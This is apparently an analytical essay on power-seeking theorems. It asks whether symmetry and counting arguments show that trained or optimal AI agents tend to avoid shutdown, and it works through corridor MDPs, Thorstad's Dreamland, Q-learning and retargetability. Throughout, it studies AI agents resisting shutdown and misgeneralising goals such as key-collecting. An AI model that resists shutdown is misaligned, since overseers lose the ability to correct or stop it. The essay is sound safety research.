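| Choice | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
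| up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| down, then first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| down, then second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery for going up into the first lottery for going down, so going down offers a copy of the lottery for going up and one more lottery. But the three lotteries differ only in how they divide a probability of 5/6 between outcomes 1 and 2. An agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and the two preferences are equally likely.

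This example also reveals a gap in Theorem 6.13. If we treat the three outcomes as absorbing states, the second lottery is non-dominated and is not a copy of the lottery for going up, so the theorem as stated implies that "most reward functions favour up" is false. But the claim is true, because in every orbit as many reward functions favour up as favour down, and "most" requires only at least as many. The weak half of the theorem is unaffected, but the strict half needs a further condition when transitions are random.

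### Where the shutdown probability comes from

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. How likely is it that going to off is optimal in the corridor example without the countdown?

Leaving aside the reward at start, going to off is worth γ/(1 − γ) · r(off). Going through the corridor is worth γ · r(corridor) + γ²/(1 − γ) · M, where M is the higher of the two rooms' rewards. Multiplying both by (1 − γ)/γ shows that off is better exactly when

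r(off) > (1 − γ) · r(corridor) + γM.

The right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, and a uniform draw exceeds a number x in that range with probability 1 − x. Since r(off) is independent of the other rewards, the probability that off is optimal is 1 minus the average of the right-hand side. The corridor's reward averages 1/2, and the higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3. The probability is therefore

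1 − (1 − γ)/2 − 2γ/3 = 1/2 − γ/6.

For the version with the countdown state, a longer calculation of the same kind gives 1/3 + c²/12 − c³/30 when γ is at least 1/2, where c = (1 − γ)/γ.

| γ | Probability that shutdown is optimal | The same with a countdown state |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.383 |
| 0.9 | 0.350 | 0.334 |
| close to 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The countdown state determines whether Proposition 6.9 applies, but it changes the probability of shutdown by only a few percentage points. Shutdown is less likely than not in both versions, mainly because the agent receives the better of two draws if it enters the corridor and only one draw if it goes to off.

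That advantage depends on the rooms' rewards being independent. Suppose instead that a single uniform draw sets the reward for both rooms. M then averages 1/2, and off is optimal with probability 1/2 at every discount rate. The environment and its automorphisms haven't changed, and the new distribution is also invariant under swapping the rooms.

Making all permutations of the rewards equally likely isn't enough either. We saw that with γ at 0.5, off is optimal in 16 of the 30 distinct permutations of the rewards 10, 10, 8, 0, 0. If each has a probability of 1/30, the distribution is permutation-invariant, and shutdown is slightly more likely than not to be optimal.

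These arguments use two different symmetries. The symmetry between the two rooms is a property of the environment, and anyone can verify it from the transition table. The symmetry between off and room A is a property of someone's beliefs about which goals are likely, so it can't be checked against the table. Under average reward, the corridor's two-to-one advantage comes from the second symmetry.

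### Should beliefs about goals be symmetric?

The main argument for symmetric beliefs is based on ignorance. Tarsney asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its final goals. He argues that we should then have no initial bias between outcomes, so every way of assigning a given set of utilities to the outcomes should be equally likely. He adds that the only utility functions we should rule out in advance are those that make the agent indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't assume that utilities are uniformly distributed or independent.

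Turner and colleagues give a similar motivation. People may know the environment in which they will deploy a system but not the exact form of its reward, and they may want to reason about future systems whose details nobody knows yet. Turner and colleagues also note that independent uniform rewards have the highest possible entropy, which roughly means they add the least information beyond the range of the rewards.

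But someone who knows the transitions is not completely ignorant. If the principle is to treat alike whatever the evidence doesn't distinguish, it requires us to treat room A and room B alike, but not to treat off like either of them, because the transition table distinguishes off from both rooms. On this reading, ignorance supports only invariance under automorphisms.

One could reply that a difference in transitions is not by itself evidence of a difference in value. If we have no idea how an agent's goals relate to the structure of its environment, the fact that the off state is one step away gives us no reason to expect a higher or lower reward there. The reply is fair in that case, but it is less convincing when people have designed the agent, because designers know which state is off and usually have views about it.

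Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this the problem of designer neutrality. We want to know what is likely given the choices designers will make, and a theorem that leaves out those choices shows at most that designers need to use some judgment. Choosing a good reward function may be hard, but Thorstad insists that this needs a separate argument. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that this may still be hard.

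Suppose that designers succeed in making shutdown optimal with probability w, and that otherwise the rewards are independent and uniform. For γ close to 1, shutdown is then optimal with probability w + (1 − w)/3. This is more than one half once w exceeds 1/4, so even a modest chance of success outweighs the two-to-one majority.

Tarsney's use of the symmetric distribution is compatible with this. He treats the distribution as describing a default tendency, which matters if developers can't be very confident before deployment that they have removed it. In the calculation, the default applies in the remaining cases, where the designers fail.

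However, failures are probably not random permutations either. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys and came to value collecting the keys. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Its goal was wrong, but closely related to the intended one and to the structure of the training environment.

An agent with a goal like this may have more reason to avoid shutdown than an agent with random goals, because there are no keys to collect in off. If off gives a reward of 0, the corridor doesn't give a negative reward, and at least one of the rooms gives a positive one, entering the corridor is certain to be optimal. Giving up the symmetric distribution can therefore make shutdown avoidance more likely as well as less likely. For ordinary tasks that an agent can only do while it is running, this argument is stronger than the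 one from permutations, and it doesn't use symmetry.

Some defenders of the theorems have argued online that the results would still hold if simpler goals were more likely. A short program can permute any reward function, so the permuted version is only slightly more complex than the original. But the usual simplicity weighting halves the probability for each additional bit of program length. If describing the permutation takes ten bits, the permuted version is guaranteed only about a thousandth of the original's weight. A majority could then depend on having enough permuted versions to make up for their lower weight.

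Thorstad also shows that symmetric beliefs can favour shutdown. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and most reward functions favour entering it. In the corridor example, suppose we replace off with three shutdown states that the agent can stay in or move between. With independent uniform rewards and average reward, the probability that shutdown is optimal rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

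Thorstad poses a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because they would value all its states about equally, it was a mistake to treat the rewards of different states as freely exchangeable. The second answer seems more plausible for states that differ only in which sheep the agent is counting. Automorphisms can rearrange the states inside Dreamland but can't exchange any of them with a room, so they give no majority for or against entering it, however many states it has.

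## Does the conclusion depend on how states and goals are described?

Replacing the off state with three shutdown states raised the probability of shutdown from 1/3 to 3/5, although the rule for drawing rewards stayed the same. That rule gives each state its own independent reward, so its predictions depend on which states the model includes. Two people who agree about everything that could happen in an environment can therefore make different predictions if one describes it with more states than the other.

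### Merging and splitting states

Suppose a single state called "room" replaces rooms A and B in the description of the corridor example. Off is then optimal when its reward exceeds a weighted average of the corridor's and the room's rewards. With independent uniform rewards, this happens with probability 1/2 at every discount rate, compared with 1/2 − γ/6 when the rooms are separate. Merging the rooms means assuming that no goal distinguishes between them, so it has the same effect as letting one draw set the reward for both.

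Splitting a state also changes the prediction, and the direction of the change depends on whether the agent chooses which of the new states it enters. Suppose off has a status light that is permanently red or green, and the model treats the two colours as separate states. If the agent can choose the colour, shutting down gives it the better of two reward draws, just as the corridor does. If a coin flip at shutdown sets the colour, the agent can expect only the average of two draws, x. Both rooms have rewards below x with probability x², so the probability that shutting down is best is the mean of x², which is 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24.

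| Description (average reward) | Probability that off is optimal |
|---|---|
| the original five states | 1/3 |
| rooms A and B merged | 1/2 |
| off split in two, agent chooses | 1/2 |
| off split in two, chance decides | 7/24 (about 0.29) |

An agent whose goal has nothing to do with the light would behave the same under every description of "off". The prediction changes because the rule treats each listed state as something an agent might care about separately.

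### Dreamland with n states

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a region called Dreamland, which can be split in this way into any number of states. If Dreamland has n states, and the agent can stay in any of them or move to any other, then under average reward the agent does best to settle in a single state. It can settle in one of the n Dreamland states or one of the two rooms, and with independent uniform rewards each of these n + 2 states is equally likely to be the best. The corridor is therefore optimal with probability 2/(n + 2).

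| States in Dreamland | Probability that the corridor is optimal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/5 |
| 8 | 1/5 |
| 98 | 1/50 |

The formula assumes that the agent can stay in the same state, but Thorstad's description says only that each state is one step from every other. If the agent had to keep moving, it would do best to alternate between the two best states. The corridor would then be optimal with probability 0.58 for n = 3 and 0.29 for n = 8, and Dreamland would need four states instead of three to be the more likely choice.

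Thorstad requires only that Dreamland be large enough. Three states are enough for most reward functions to favour Dreamland over the corridor at every discount rate, if the agent can stay in each state. We can match the corridor with the state where the agent enters Dreamland, and the two rooms with the other two states. Every course of action through the corridor then has a counterpart in Dreamland with the same timing, so Proposition 6.9 of Turner and colleagues applies. Three states are also enough in their environment with a left and a right room.

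### If agents would enter Dreamland

Anyone who accepts the counting argument for shutdown avoidance should accept that most reward functions favour Dreamland. Turner had already accepted a similar conclusion in *MDPs are not subjective* (2021), where he grants that if Pac-Man's death were really five googolplex different end states, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

If rewards were independent and uniform, Dreamland would be the easy remedy that Thorstad describes, and 998 states would reduce the probability of choosing the corridor to 0.2 per cent. But the key-collecting agent would find no keys in Dreamland either, so it would enter the corridor however many states Dreamland had. Agents that do useful work are likely to resemble the key-collecting agent, because an agent that prefers Dreamland from the start does no work.

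So Dreamland would be a good safeguard against agents with random goals, but not against agents that care about their tasks. This is compatible with Thorstad's point that the threat and the remedy rest on the same assumption. Someone can consistently fear shutdown avoidance and reject the remedy if their fear is based on agents like the key collector rather than on counting permuted reward functions.

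### If agents would value its states alike

Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the other reply to his dilemma, that agents would value Dreamland's states about equally. We can treat Dreamland as a single shutdown state if there is a homomorphism that maps all n of its states to off and every other state to itself. This map satisfies the transition equation because every action in Dreamland keeps the agent in Dreamland, just as every action in off keeps it in off. It satisfies the reward equation if and only if all n states give the same reward, in which case the merger is exact and n makes no difference. If the rewards of the merged state and the two rooms are independent and uniform, the corridor is again optimal with probability 2/3 under average reward.

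For other goals, the merged model can make the wrong prediction, as it did for rooms with different rewards. If one of eight Dreamland states gives a reward of 10, the other seven give 0 and both rooms give 5, the agent should enter Dreamland, but a model that averages the eight rewards predicts that the agent will enter the corridor.

The agent's indifference doesn't have to be perfect, though. Let a single uniform draw set a base reward for all of Dreamland, and let each state add its own independent bonus, drawn uniformly between 0 and ε. However many states there are, the best one pays at most ε more than the base. The probability that Dreamland is optimal is therefore at least 1/3 and at most

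(1 − ε³)/3 + ε.

For ε = 0.01, the upper limit is 0.343. It passes one half at about ε = 0.17, so most of these agents choose Dreamland, however large it is, only if they care noticeably about which sheep they are counting.

Thorstad is right that this reply gives up counting states. We can still count the distinctions that goals make, but we must then apply the same test outside Dreamland. If agents wouldn't care which room they were in, we should merge the rooms too, and shutdown is as likely to be optimal as not. Most goals plausibly distinguish more finely between things a running agent can do than between ways of being idle. But this is a claim about goals, and we can't derive it from the transition table or the number of permutations.

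### Rewards for actions, states and histories

The prediction also depends on what the reward is attached to. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player's first action can be up, down, left, right or jump. Suppose every action except down leads to death.

If rewards attach to the first action and the agent takes the action with the highest reward, down is one of five candidates, so in every orbit at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other actions as favour down. But if rewards attach to later outcomes, most reward functions favour down, because a living player can bring about more of those outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents less worrying, but also less useful, if designers can redirect them only between immediate actions.

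Rewards can also be assigned to whole histories. Suppose we change the corridor example so that, from either room, left leads to room A and right leads to room B, and the agent makes ten moves. The table shows the number of alternatives for different kinds of reward. For the last column, we assume that each alternative has an independent, uniformly distributed value and that the agent picks the best.

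| What has value | Alternatives with shutdown | Alternatives through the corridor | Probability that shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first action | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| the state where the agent settles | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| the sequence of states | 1 | 512 | 1/513 |
| the sequence of states and actions | 512 | 512 | 1/2 |

After entering the corridor, the agent makes nine choices between the rooms, which gives 2⁹ = 512 sequences of states. After shutdown there is only one sequence, because the agent stays in off. If histories include actions as well as states, there are also 512 histories with shutdown, because going left in off and going right in off count as different even though the state stays the same.

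Shutdown avoidance is therefore almost certain for random goals about sequences of states and disappears for random goals that also cover actions. The figure of 1/513 is no better supported than the others, because most of the goals used to calculate it reward visiting the rooms in an arbitrary order, and few designers would try to give an agent such a goal.

In practice, rewards usually depend on a few features. Turner and Tadepalli consider a reward that adds up a fixed weight for each item the player holds at the end of an episode. In the part of the game they discuss, the player can find a key in the first room but must leave to get a sword. If both weights are positive, as they assume, an optimal player always leaves, since a key and a sword are worth more than a key alone. But if both weights are negative, an optimal player collects nothing and has no need to leave, and exchanging the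 two weights doesn't change this. The claim that most permutations favour leaving thus depends on designers rewarding items instead of penalising them, which is a safe assumption about this game but isn't a symmetry.

### An environment with a record of every action

Adding actions to the history is equivalent to adding a log of past actions to the state. A commenter called Ofer used this equivalence to object to the power-seeking theorems, and Turner replied in the comments on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, another version of his 2021 post. Ofer imagines a student who writes down every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state. The environment becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and if rewards are independent and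 identically distributed, every state has the same POWER.

In the original corridor example, including a log of the first two moves in the state is enough to remove the corridor's advantage. Left-left and left-right then end in two different off states, right-left ends in room A, and right-right ends in room B. Under average reward with independent uniform rewards, the probability of shutdown rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

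The log also creates an automorphism. The new environment is a symmetric tree, so swapping everything that follows left at start with everything that follows right preserves all the transitions. Off and the corridor are now interchangeable even under the strict rule. If the distribution over rewards is invariant under this swap and ties have probability zero, shutdown is optimal with probability exactly 1/2.

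Merging states can have the same effect. If we merge the two rooms and put a countdown state before off, start leads to two branches of equal length, and swapping them is an automorphism. No automorphism mapped one branch to the other while the rooms were separate. So requiring automorphisms still leaves the choice of states arbitrary, even though it rules out arbitrary rearrangements of rewards.

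Turner answers that a reward function on the original states becomes one that ignores the log, and each action is as likely to be optimal as before. The probability changes only if we discard the old distribution and give each combination of state and log its own independent reward. In homomorphism terms, we can delete the log without loss for exactly those goals that ignore it. A distribution over such goals is usually not invariant under the new swap, because the swap turns a function that gives the same reward in both versions of off into one that gives the same reward in both rooms.

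Turner adds that a log makes it easy to reward any sequence of actions directly. Getting Pac-Man to circle the level anticlockwise, for example, is much harder with rewards on ordinary states.

Ofer replied that a log is a tiny part of the world and shouldn't affect what most goals favour. Many environments also contain such a record even without a logger. If an environment's laws are deterministic and reversible, its present state determines its past, usually including the agent's past actions. Turner objected that a real record, such as security camera footage, stops reflecting the agent's choices once the agent is destroyed, whereas Ofer's log keeps recording them.

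Ofer and Turner nevertheless agree about much of what matters for prediction. Ofer thinks we should weight goals by how likely we are to encounter an AI that pursues them, which would favour simple goals. Turner expects the goals people give to agents to be highly structured, so he still expects shutdown avoidance in practice. Neither view follows from giving equal weight to all reward functions on the logged states.

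### Does the agent's architecture settle the description?

Turner's main reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that we can't choose the states at will. Whoever builds an agent decides what it observes, such as camera images or Pac-Man screens, and which signals it can send as actions, such as numbers to a motor. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, these encodings and the environment's dynamics fix the states, actions and transitions. One can therefore check the claim that Pac-Man's death is five googolplex states against the encoding and find that it is false.

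Another commenter objected that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the encoding. A designer could give Pac-Man just three states: the start, death by the ghost, and living happily ever after. Avoiding the ghost would then no longer offer more options than dying. Turner replied that the encoding doesn't have to be unique. He proposed predicting what agents will do by considering which encodings of the environment designers might use, estimating which rewards they would assign under each, and then applying the theorems. He thought it plausible, but did not claim, that the encoding makes little difference in practice.

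The reply succeeds against objections that only redescribe the environment. If an agent's observations distinguish room A from room B, a model that merges the rooms leaves out reward functions that designers could give the agent. A blog that the agent can't observe is not part of its state. But the reply doesn't help with Dreamland, because Dreamland changes the environment. An agent in Dreamland has real choices, and if its encoding distinguishes the n states, Turner's own method counts all n states.

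Ordinary design decisions can also change the count. Turner's Pac-Man model assumes that the game-over screen shows the final position, so different deaths can be different states. If the screen always looked the same and every game eventually ended in death, there would be only one long-run outcome, and under average reward an optimal player would be indifferent between dying now and dying later.

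Ofer gives the example of a sales chatbot whose state is the text of the conversation. If the text includes messages sent after the customer closes the window, the chatbot always has the same range of options, and its POWER is constant when rewards are independent and identically distributed. Turner agreed that most goals then favour no particular reply. If the conversation ended when the customer left, a reply that drove the customer away would cut off all later options, as shutdown does.

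Even a complete description of the architecture only determines which reward functions are possible. A black-and-white camera with 100 by 100 pixels can distinguish 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ images, but a reward for a clean floor may depend on a single feature of them. In that case, whether the agent should avoid being switched off depends on whether the floor can be clean while the robot is off and whether the robot has to be running to clean it, not on how many images show a switched-off robot.

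## What do symmetry arguments establish about trained policies?

Training may not produce an optimal policy even when a designer has chosen the states and the reward, so predictions about trained policies also depend on the training procedure. Relevant properties include whether changing the reward changes the policy that training produces, and whether the procedure treats relabelled inputs alike.

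### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli replace the optimal policy with a function p(X | θ), the probability that a decision procedure with setting θ brings about an outcome in the set X. The setting is usually a reward function, but it can be anything whose entries we can permute. Let A contain only the off state and let B contain the two rooms. The procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ reverses every choice of A:

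if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ).

Since φ never sends two settings to the same one, at least as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A.

The n-fold version uses n permutations, φ₁ to φₙ. Each must turn every setting in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B and that the procedure allows. Two different permutations must never produce the same setting, even from different starting settings. If k members of an orbit favour A, each permutation produces k members that favour B, and these n groups don't overlap, so at least nk members favour B. Leaving out ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit therefore favours B, the same bound as for optimal policies.

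Turner and Tadepalli show that the same majorities hold for any rule, optimal or not, that chooses among outcomes using only their expected utilities, provided B contains n copies of A and the matching permutations preserve the full set of options. For example, there are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to off and the two rooms. An agent that minimises reward goes to off in two of the six versions and to a room in four, the same split as for an agent that maximises it. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 never goes to off when off is worth 0, and goes there half the time otherwise. Even an agent that ignores rewards and picks one of the three outcomes at random counts as retargetable, because it never favours off and so has no preference to reverse, but an agent that always picks off does not.

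These rules all assume that the agent can pick an outcome and then bring it about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. In the corridor example, an agent that picks its final state at random avoids the off state with probability 2/3, but an agent that picks each move at random avoids it with probability 1/2. A learner at the start of training is more like the agent that picks each move at random.

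### A learner with five arms

Turner and Tadepalli prove one result about a learning procedure. The learner faces a bandit problem, which is a choice among actions, called arms, with no states to move between. This problem has five arms with fixed rewards and lasts 100 trials. The learner usually pulls the arm with the highest estimated reward, but with probability ε it tries one of the other four. After each pull it replaces its estimate for that arm with the reward it received, and after the last trial it keeps the arm with the highest estimate.

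If one arm is strictly best, the learner ends up choosing that arm as long as it has pulled it once. The chance of never pulling it is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which is about 8 per cent for ε = 0.1. Swapping the first arm's reward with any other arm's therefore redirects the learner. Since there are four other arms, the learner ends up choosing one of them in at least four times as many versions as it ends up choosing the first.

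However, the proof handles equal rewards by appealing to the symmetry of the arms, which requires a learner that treats them alike. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and ties go to the lowest-numbered arm, as they do in many programs. If two arms give a reward of 1 and three give 0, the rewards can be assigned in ten ways. The learner usually settles on the first arm in the four assignments where that arm gives 1, so the majority for the other arms is only six to four. If all five arms give 1, there is only one assignment, and the learner nearly always chooses the first arm.

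### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a harder test because rewards are rare. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether a trained agent leaves the first room when its reward depends on which items it holds at the end. They compare DQN, a 2015 system that combines Q-learning with a neural network, with Go-Explore, a later system that returns to promising places and explores from there.

DQN scored zero in published experiments, which suggests that it never picked up the key in the first room. All the other items lie beyond that room, and the player needs the key to get out. Every reward function based on items therefore gives DQN only zeros, so it learns the same behaviour whatever the items are worth, and permuting their values cannot make it leave the room.

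The analysis combines claims with very different support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A player that maximises reward over final screens leaves the room for most reward functions | proved, assuming that many more screens require leaving than staying |
| A player that maximises a positive weighted count of items leaves for most weightings | proved, with a ratio of at least three to one |
| A learner that can explore three more rooms and fetch the sword is retargetable | argued informally, on the assumption that it has these abilities |
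| DQN is not retargetable out of the first room | inferred from its published score |
| Go-Explore is retargetable | expected, because it explores well |
| More impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and advanced ones will train agents that seek power for most rewards | speculation, which the paper labels as such |

The third claim is nearly trivial when all items have positive values, because a capable player then always leaves, as we saw. The speculation in the last row is reasonable as a claim about abilities, since a learner can't be redirected to an outcome it can't find, and better exploration removes that obstacle. But even if a learner can be redirected, we still don't know which rewards its designers will use.

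### Relabelling the reward relabels the trained policies

For automorphisms there is a more general result, which doesn't require the learner to be any good. Let θ now stand for everything the learner stores, such as a table of estimated values, network weights and past experience. For an automorphism φ with state map f and action maps gₛ, let φθ be the relabelled contents. In a table, the entry for action a in state s moves to the entry for gₛ(a) in f(s). Suppose that:

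- the random initial contents θ are distributed in the same way as φθ, and f doesn't change the distribution of starting states;
- a learner with contents φθ picks gₛ(a) in f(s) as often as a learner with contents θ picks a in s, both during training and afterwards;
- if some experience changes θ into θ′, then the relabelled experience changes φθ into φθ′.

Write D(r) for the distribution of trained policies when the reward function is r. Then

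D(φr) = φD(r).

In words, relabelling the reward relabels the distribution of trained policies.

The proof is by induction on training steps and compares two learners, one trained with reward r and the other with reward φr. At the start, the second learner's contents and state have the same distribution as the relabelled contents and state of the first. Suppose this is true of their entire histories up to some step. The second learner is then as likely to choose gₛ(a) as the first is to choose a. The next states match because φ preserves every transition probability, the rewards match by the definition of φr, and the new contents match by the assumption about updates. The claim therefore holds after the next step too, and so at the end of training.

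This is the counterpart, for trained policies, of the result that every orbit is unanimous. In the corridor example, if 70 per cent of runs end in off with the rewards 10, 5, 0, then 70 per cent also do with 10, 0, 5, because only the rooms' rewards are swapped. So automorphisms again do not establish a majority for or against shutdown, even if training fails to find the best policy.

If φ also preserves the reward, then φ leaves D(r) unchanged. When both rooms give a reward of 5, runs end in room A as often as in room B. This result applies to the distribution over runs, so a single run can still favour one room.

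Tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for each state-action pair, shows how this happens. In this example, all estimates start at 0, and the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. Each episode begins at start and lasts long enough for the learner to collect some reward in the final state. The reward is 0 in off and 5 in each room.

The learner's first visit to a room raises its value estimate for the room, but not for the move into it. Q-learning updates a move using the current estimate for the state it leads to, so the estimate for the move rises only on the second visit. By its third trip through the corridor at the latest, the learner has visited one of the rooms twice, and from then on it always chooses that room. Half of all runs settle on room A and half on room B, and no run keeps alternating.

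If ties instead go to the action listed first, the learner shuts down in every episode and never reaches the rooms. At start it goes left into off and earns nothing, so both moves still have an estimate of 0 and it goes left again in the next episode.

### Permutations that change the transitions

The proof fails if we swap off with room A. To match a learner that goes left from start into off, the learner with the swapped rewards would have to reach room A in one step, but room A is two steps away. So the two learners have different experiences, and whether the swap redirects training depends on the details.

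The same Q-learner, again with random tie-breaking, shows what can go wrong when off also gives reward. The table compares the learner with an optimal policy at γ = 0.9.

| Rewards (off, room A, room B) | Optimal choice at start | Share of training runs that end in off |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 and 10, 0, 5 | off | 84% |
| 5, 10, 0 and 5, 0, 10 | corridor | 84% |
| 0, 10, 5 and 0, 5, 10 | corridor | 0% |

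Two visits to off are enough for the learner to choose it forever. The learner needs at least three trips through the corridor to settle on it, because information about a room's reward has to travel back through one more state. Which happens first depends only on which states give a reward, so it makes no difference whether the reward for off is 10 or 5. The exact share is 91/108, at any learning rate and any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

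The two versions in each row differ by an automorphism, and their shares are equal, as the relabelling result requires. But the majority across the whole orbit is reversed. Optimal policies avoid off in four of the six versions, while this learner usually ends in off in four. The learner can't be retargetable from off to the rooms, because a permutation would have to map the four versions that favour off to four distinct versions that favour the rooms, and only two do.

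More exploration restores the original majority. If a Q-learner keeps trying every action and reduces its learning rate at a suitable pace, its estimates converge to the optimal values. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under mild conditions, if a procedure converges to another procedure that has a given majority, it will have that majority after finite time. This is easy to prove for a single orbit without ties, since the orbit has finitely many members and the procedure eventually makes the right choice for each. A time limit that works for every orbit is much harder to guarantee, because rewards can be arbitrarily close together and the learner may need arbitrarily long to tell them apart.

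### Which symmetries does neural-network training keep?

Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, call a neural network training algorithm equivariant if training on transformed inputs, and then transforming each new input in the same way, gives the same distribution of trained functions as training on the original inputs. They list several standard cases of equivariance.

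| Training set-up | Transformations of the input that training treats alike |
|---|---|
| fully connected network, with first-layer weights drawn independently from one distribution | permutations |
| the same, with a distribution symmetric about zero | permutations and sign changes |
| the same, with a Gaussian distribution | permutations, sign changes and rotations |
| convolutional network whose filters wrap around the edges | shifts of the image |
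| transformer with independently drawn weights and no information about position | permutations of the tokens |

The network itself does not need to have the symmetry. Rotating the input to a fully connected network usually changes its output, but rotating all the data does not change the distribution of what the network learns.

Suppose such a network receives one input for each state, which is 1 if the agent is there and 0 otherwise. Its training treats all permutations of the states alike, but this doesn't justify the loose rule, because Abbe and Boix-Adserà transform the whole dataset. Exchanging off and room A throughout the data gives data from an environment in which room A is one step from start and off is two. Exchanging only their rewards leaves the agent in the original environment, where it collects different data. The two operations are equivalent if exchanging the states is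 an automorphism.

Action names cause another problem, because swapping the rooms means swapping left and right in the corridor but not at start. A table can be relabelled this way, but a network that computes the value of "right" for all states with shared hidden units usually can't. When the network learns that going right at start leads to reward, it may also raise its estimate for going right in the corridor, and so favour room B even though the rooms are equally good. This problem doesn't arise in the two-by-two grid, because the reflection swaps up with right and down with left in every state.

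Many ordinary design choices break the conditions of the relabelling result. Convolutional layers treat neighbouring pixels as related, so their training isn't symmetric under arbitrary permutations of pixels. If two rooms look different on camera, swapping them may not correspond to any transformation under which training is symmetric. Starting every run from the same saved weights also breaks the symmetry, since those weights can favour one room before training begins.

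Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large body of other data, is likely to matter most. An agent based on a language model doesn't start out treating "kitchen" and "cellar" alike, because the two words occur in different contexts in its training text. Its runs therefore need not end in each room equally often, even if the two rooms are interchangeable in the environment.

Designers have a good reason to break these symmetries. If an equivariant algorithm can learn one function, it can also learn every transformed version of it, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that some families of this kind are too varied to learn efficiently. In one of their examples, the network must find the remainder when the sum of its inputs, each 1 or −1, is divided by 8. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, a fully connected network with symmetric random weights can't learn this from noisy examples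 in polynomial time by stochastic gradient descent. A network designed for the task could have the answer built in.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) shows that the average output of many networks is equivariant throughout training if the training data include every transformed copy of each example, the initial weights have a symmetric distribution, and the architecture is compatible with the symmetry. Under these conditions, the distribution of networks stays symmetric as they train. Gerken and Kessel had previously proved this for infinitely wide networks. An individual network may still not be equivariant, especially on inputs unlike its training data.

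A reinforcement learner's data may not be symmetric in this way, even if the rewards are. An agent that finds room A first will collect more data about room A. The symmetry reappears only across runs, as it did with the Q-learner.

### Goals that training leaves open

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies retargetability to trained agents in situations that did not occur in training. It assumes that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the training reward. The training-compatible goal set consists of all the reward functions under which the agent's actions in the training states are optimal.

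One example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour was compatible with valuing either the coin or the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Suppose the agent enters a new state where it can shut down or continue, and that none of the states it can reach from there, including the shutdown state, occurred in training. Permuting the rewards of these unseen states doesn't affect what was optimal in training, so the permuted goal remains compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative and that the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once. If the agent can keep returning to another state, it receives that state's reward on every visit. If shutdown is optimal, swapping its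 reward with that of such a state makes continuing optimal, provided the discounted number of visits to that state exceeds 1. With n such states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals.

In the corridor example, suppose all five states are new and off gives reward only once. The discounted number of visits to a room, counting from the agent's first move, is γ/(1 − γ). When γ is above one half, this number exceeds 1, so both rooms qualify and the share is at least two thirds.

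The result owes more to the assumptions about payment than to the symmetry. At γ = 0.9, shutting down is optimal only if

r(off) > r(corridor) + 9 · (the higher of the two rooms' rewards).

If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this happens with a probability of about 0.1 per cent. If they are instead uniform between −1 and 0, which is equally symmetric, the probability is about 96 per cent, because shutdown limits a penalty that would otherwise continue.

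Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. This also requires an upper limit on rewards, since there is no uniform distribution over an unbounded range. The CoinRun result suggests that training doesn't work this way. The compatible set includes countless arbitrary assignments of reward to unseen screens, but the agent learned a goal based on a simple feature of the levels it had seen. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that encountered shutdown in training, so it doesn't show that training an agent to accept shutdown would fail.

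### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad's objection that an agent acts on its actual values, not on permuted ones, also applies to trained agents. Thorstad suggests that, on the most natural reading of the counting argument, an agent that prefers shutdown is merely lucky, because slightly different training could have given it any permutation of its values, and most permutations favour staying on. But the original theorems don't model how agents acquire values, so they don't establish which permutations could easily have arisen.

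Thorstad compares this with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would describe a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, many more permutations favour crime, but the person is hardly more likely to commit one. This is a serious problem for the counting argument, because the share n/(n + 1) rises with every outcome we add, while the probability that training produces an agent that wants one of those outcomes may barely change.

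Thorstad expects capable systems trained on broad data to learn better than this. When OpenAI's language model GPT-4o was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused the suggestion of infecting everyone with tumours to speed up research. The refusal is some evidence that the model hasn't learned an arbitrary permutation of human values, but weaker evidence about what an agent will do in a long task, where nobody asks whether each step is acceptable.

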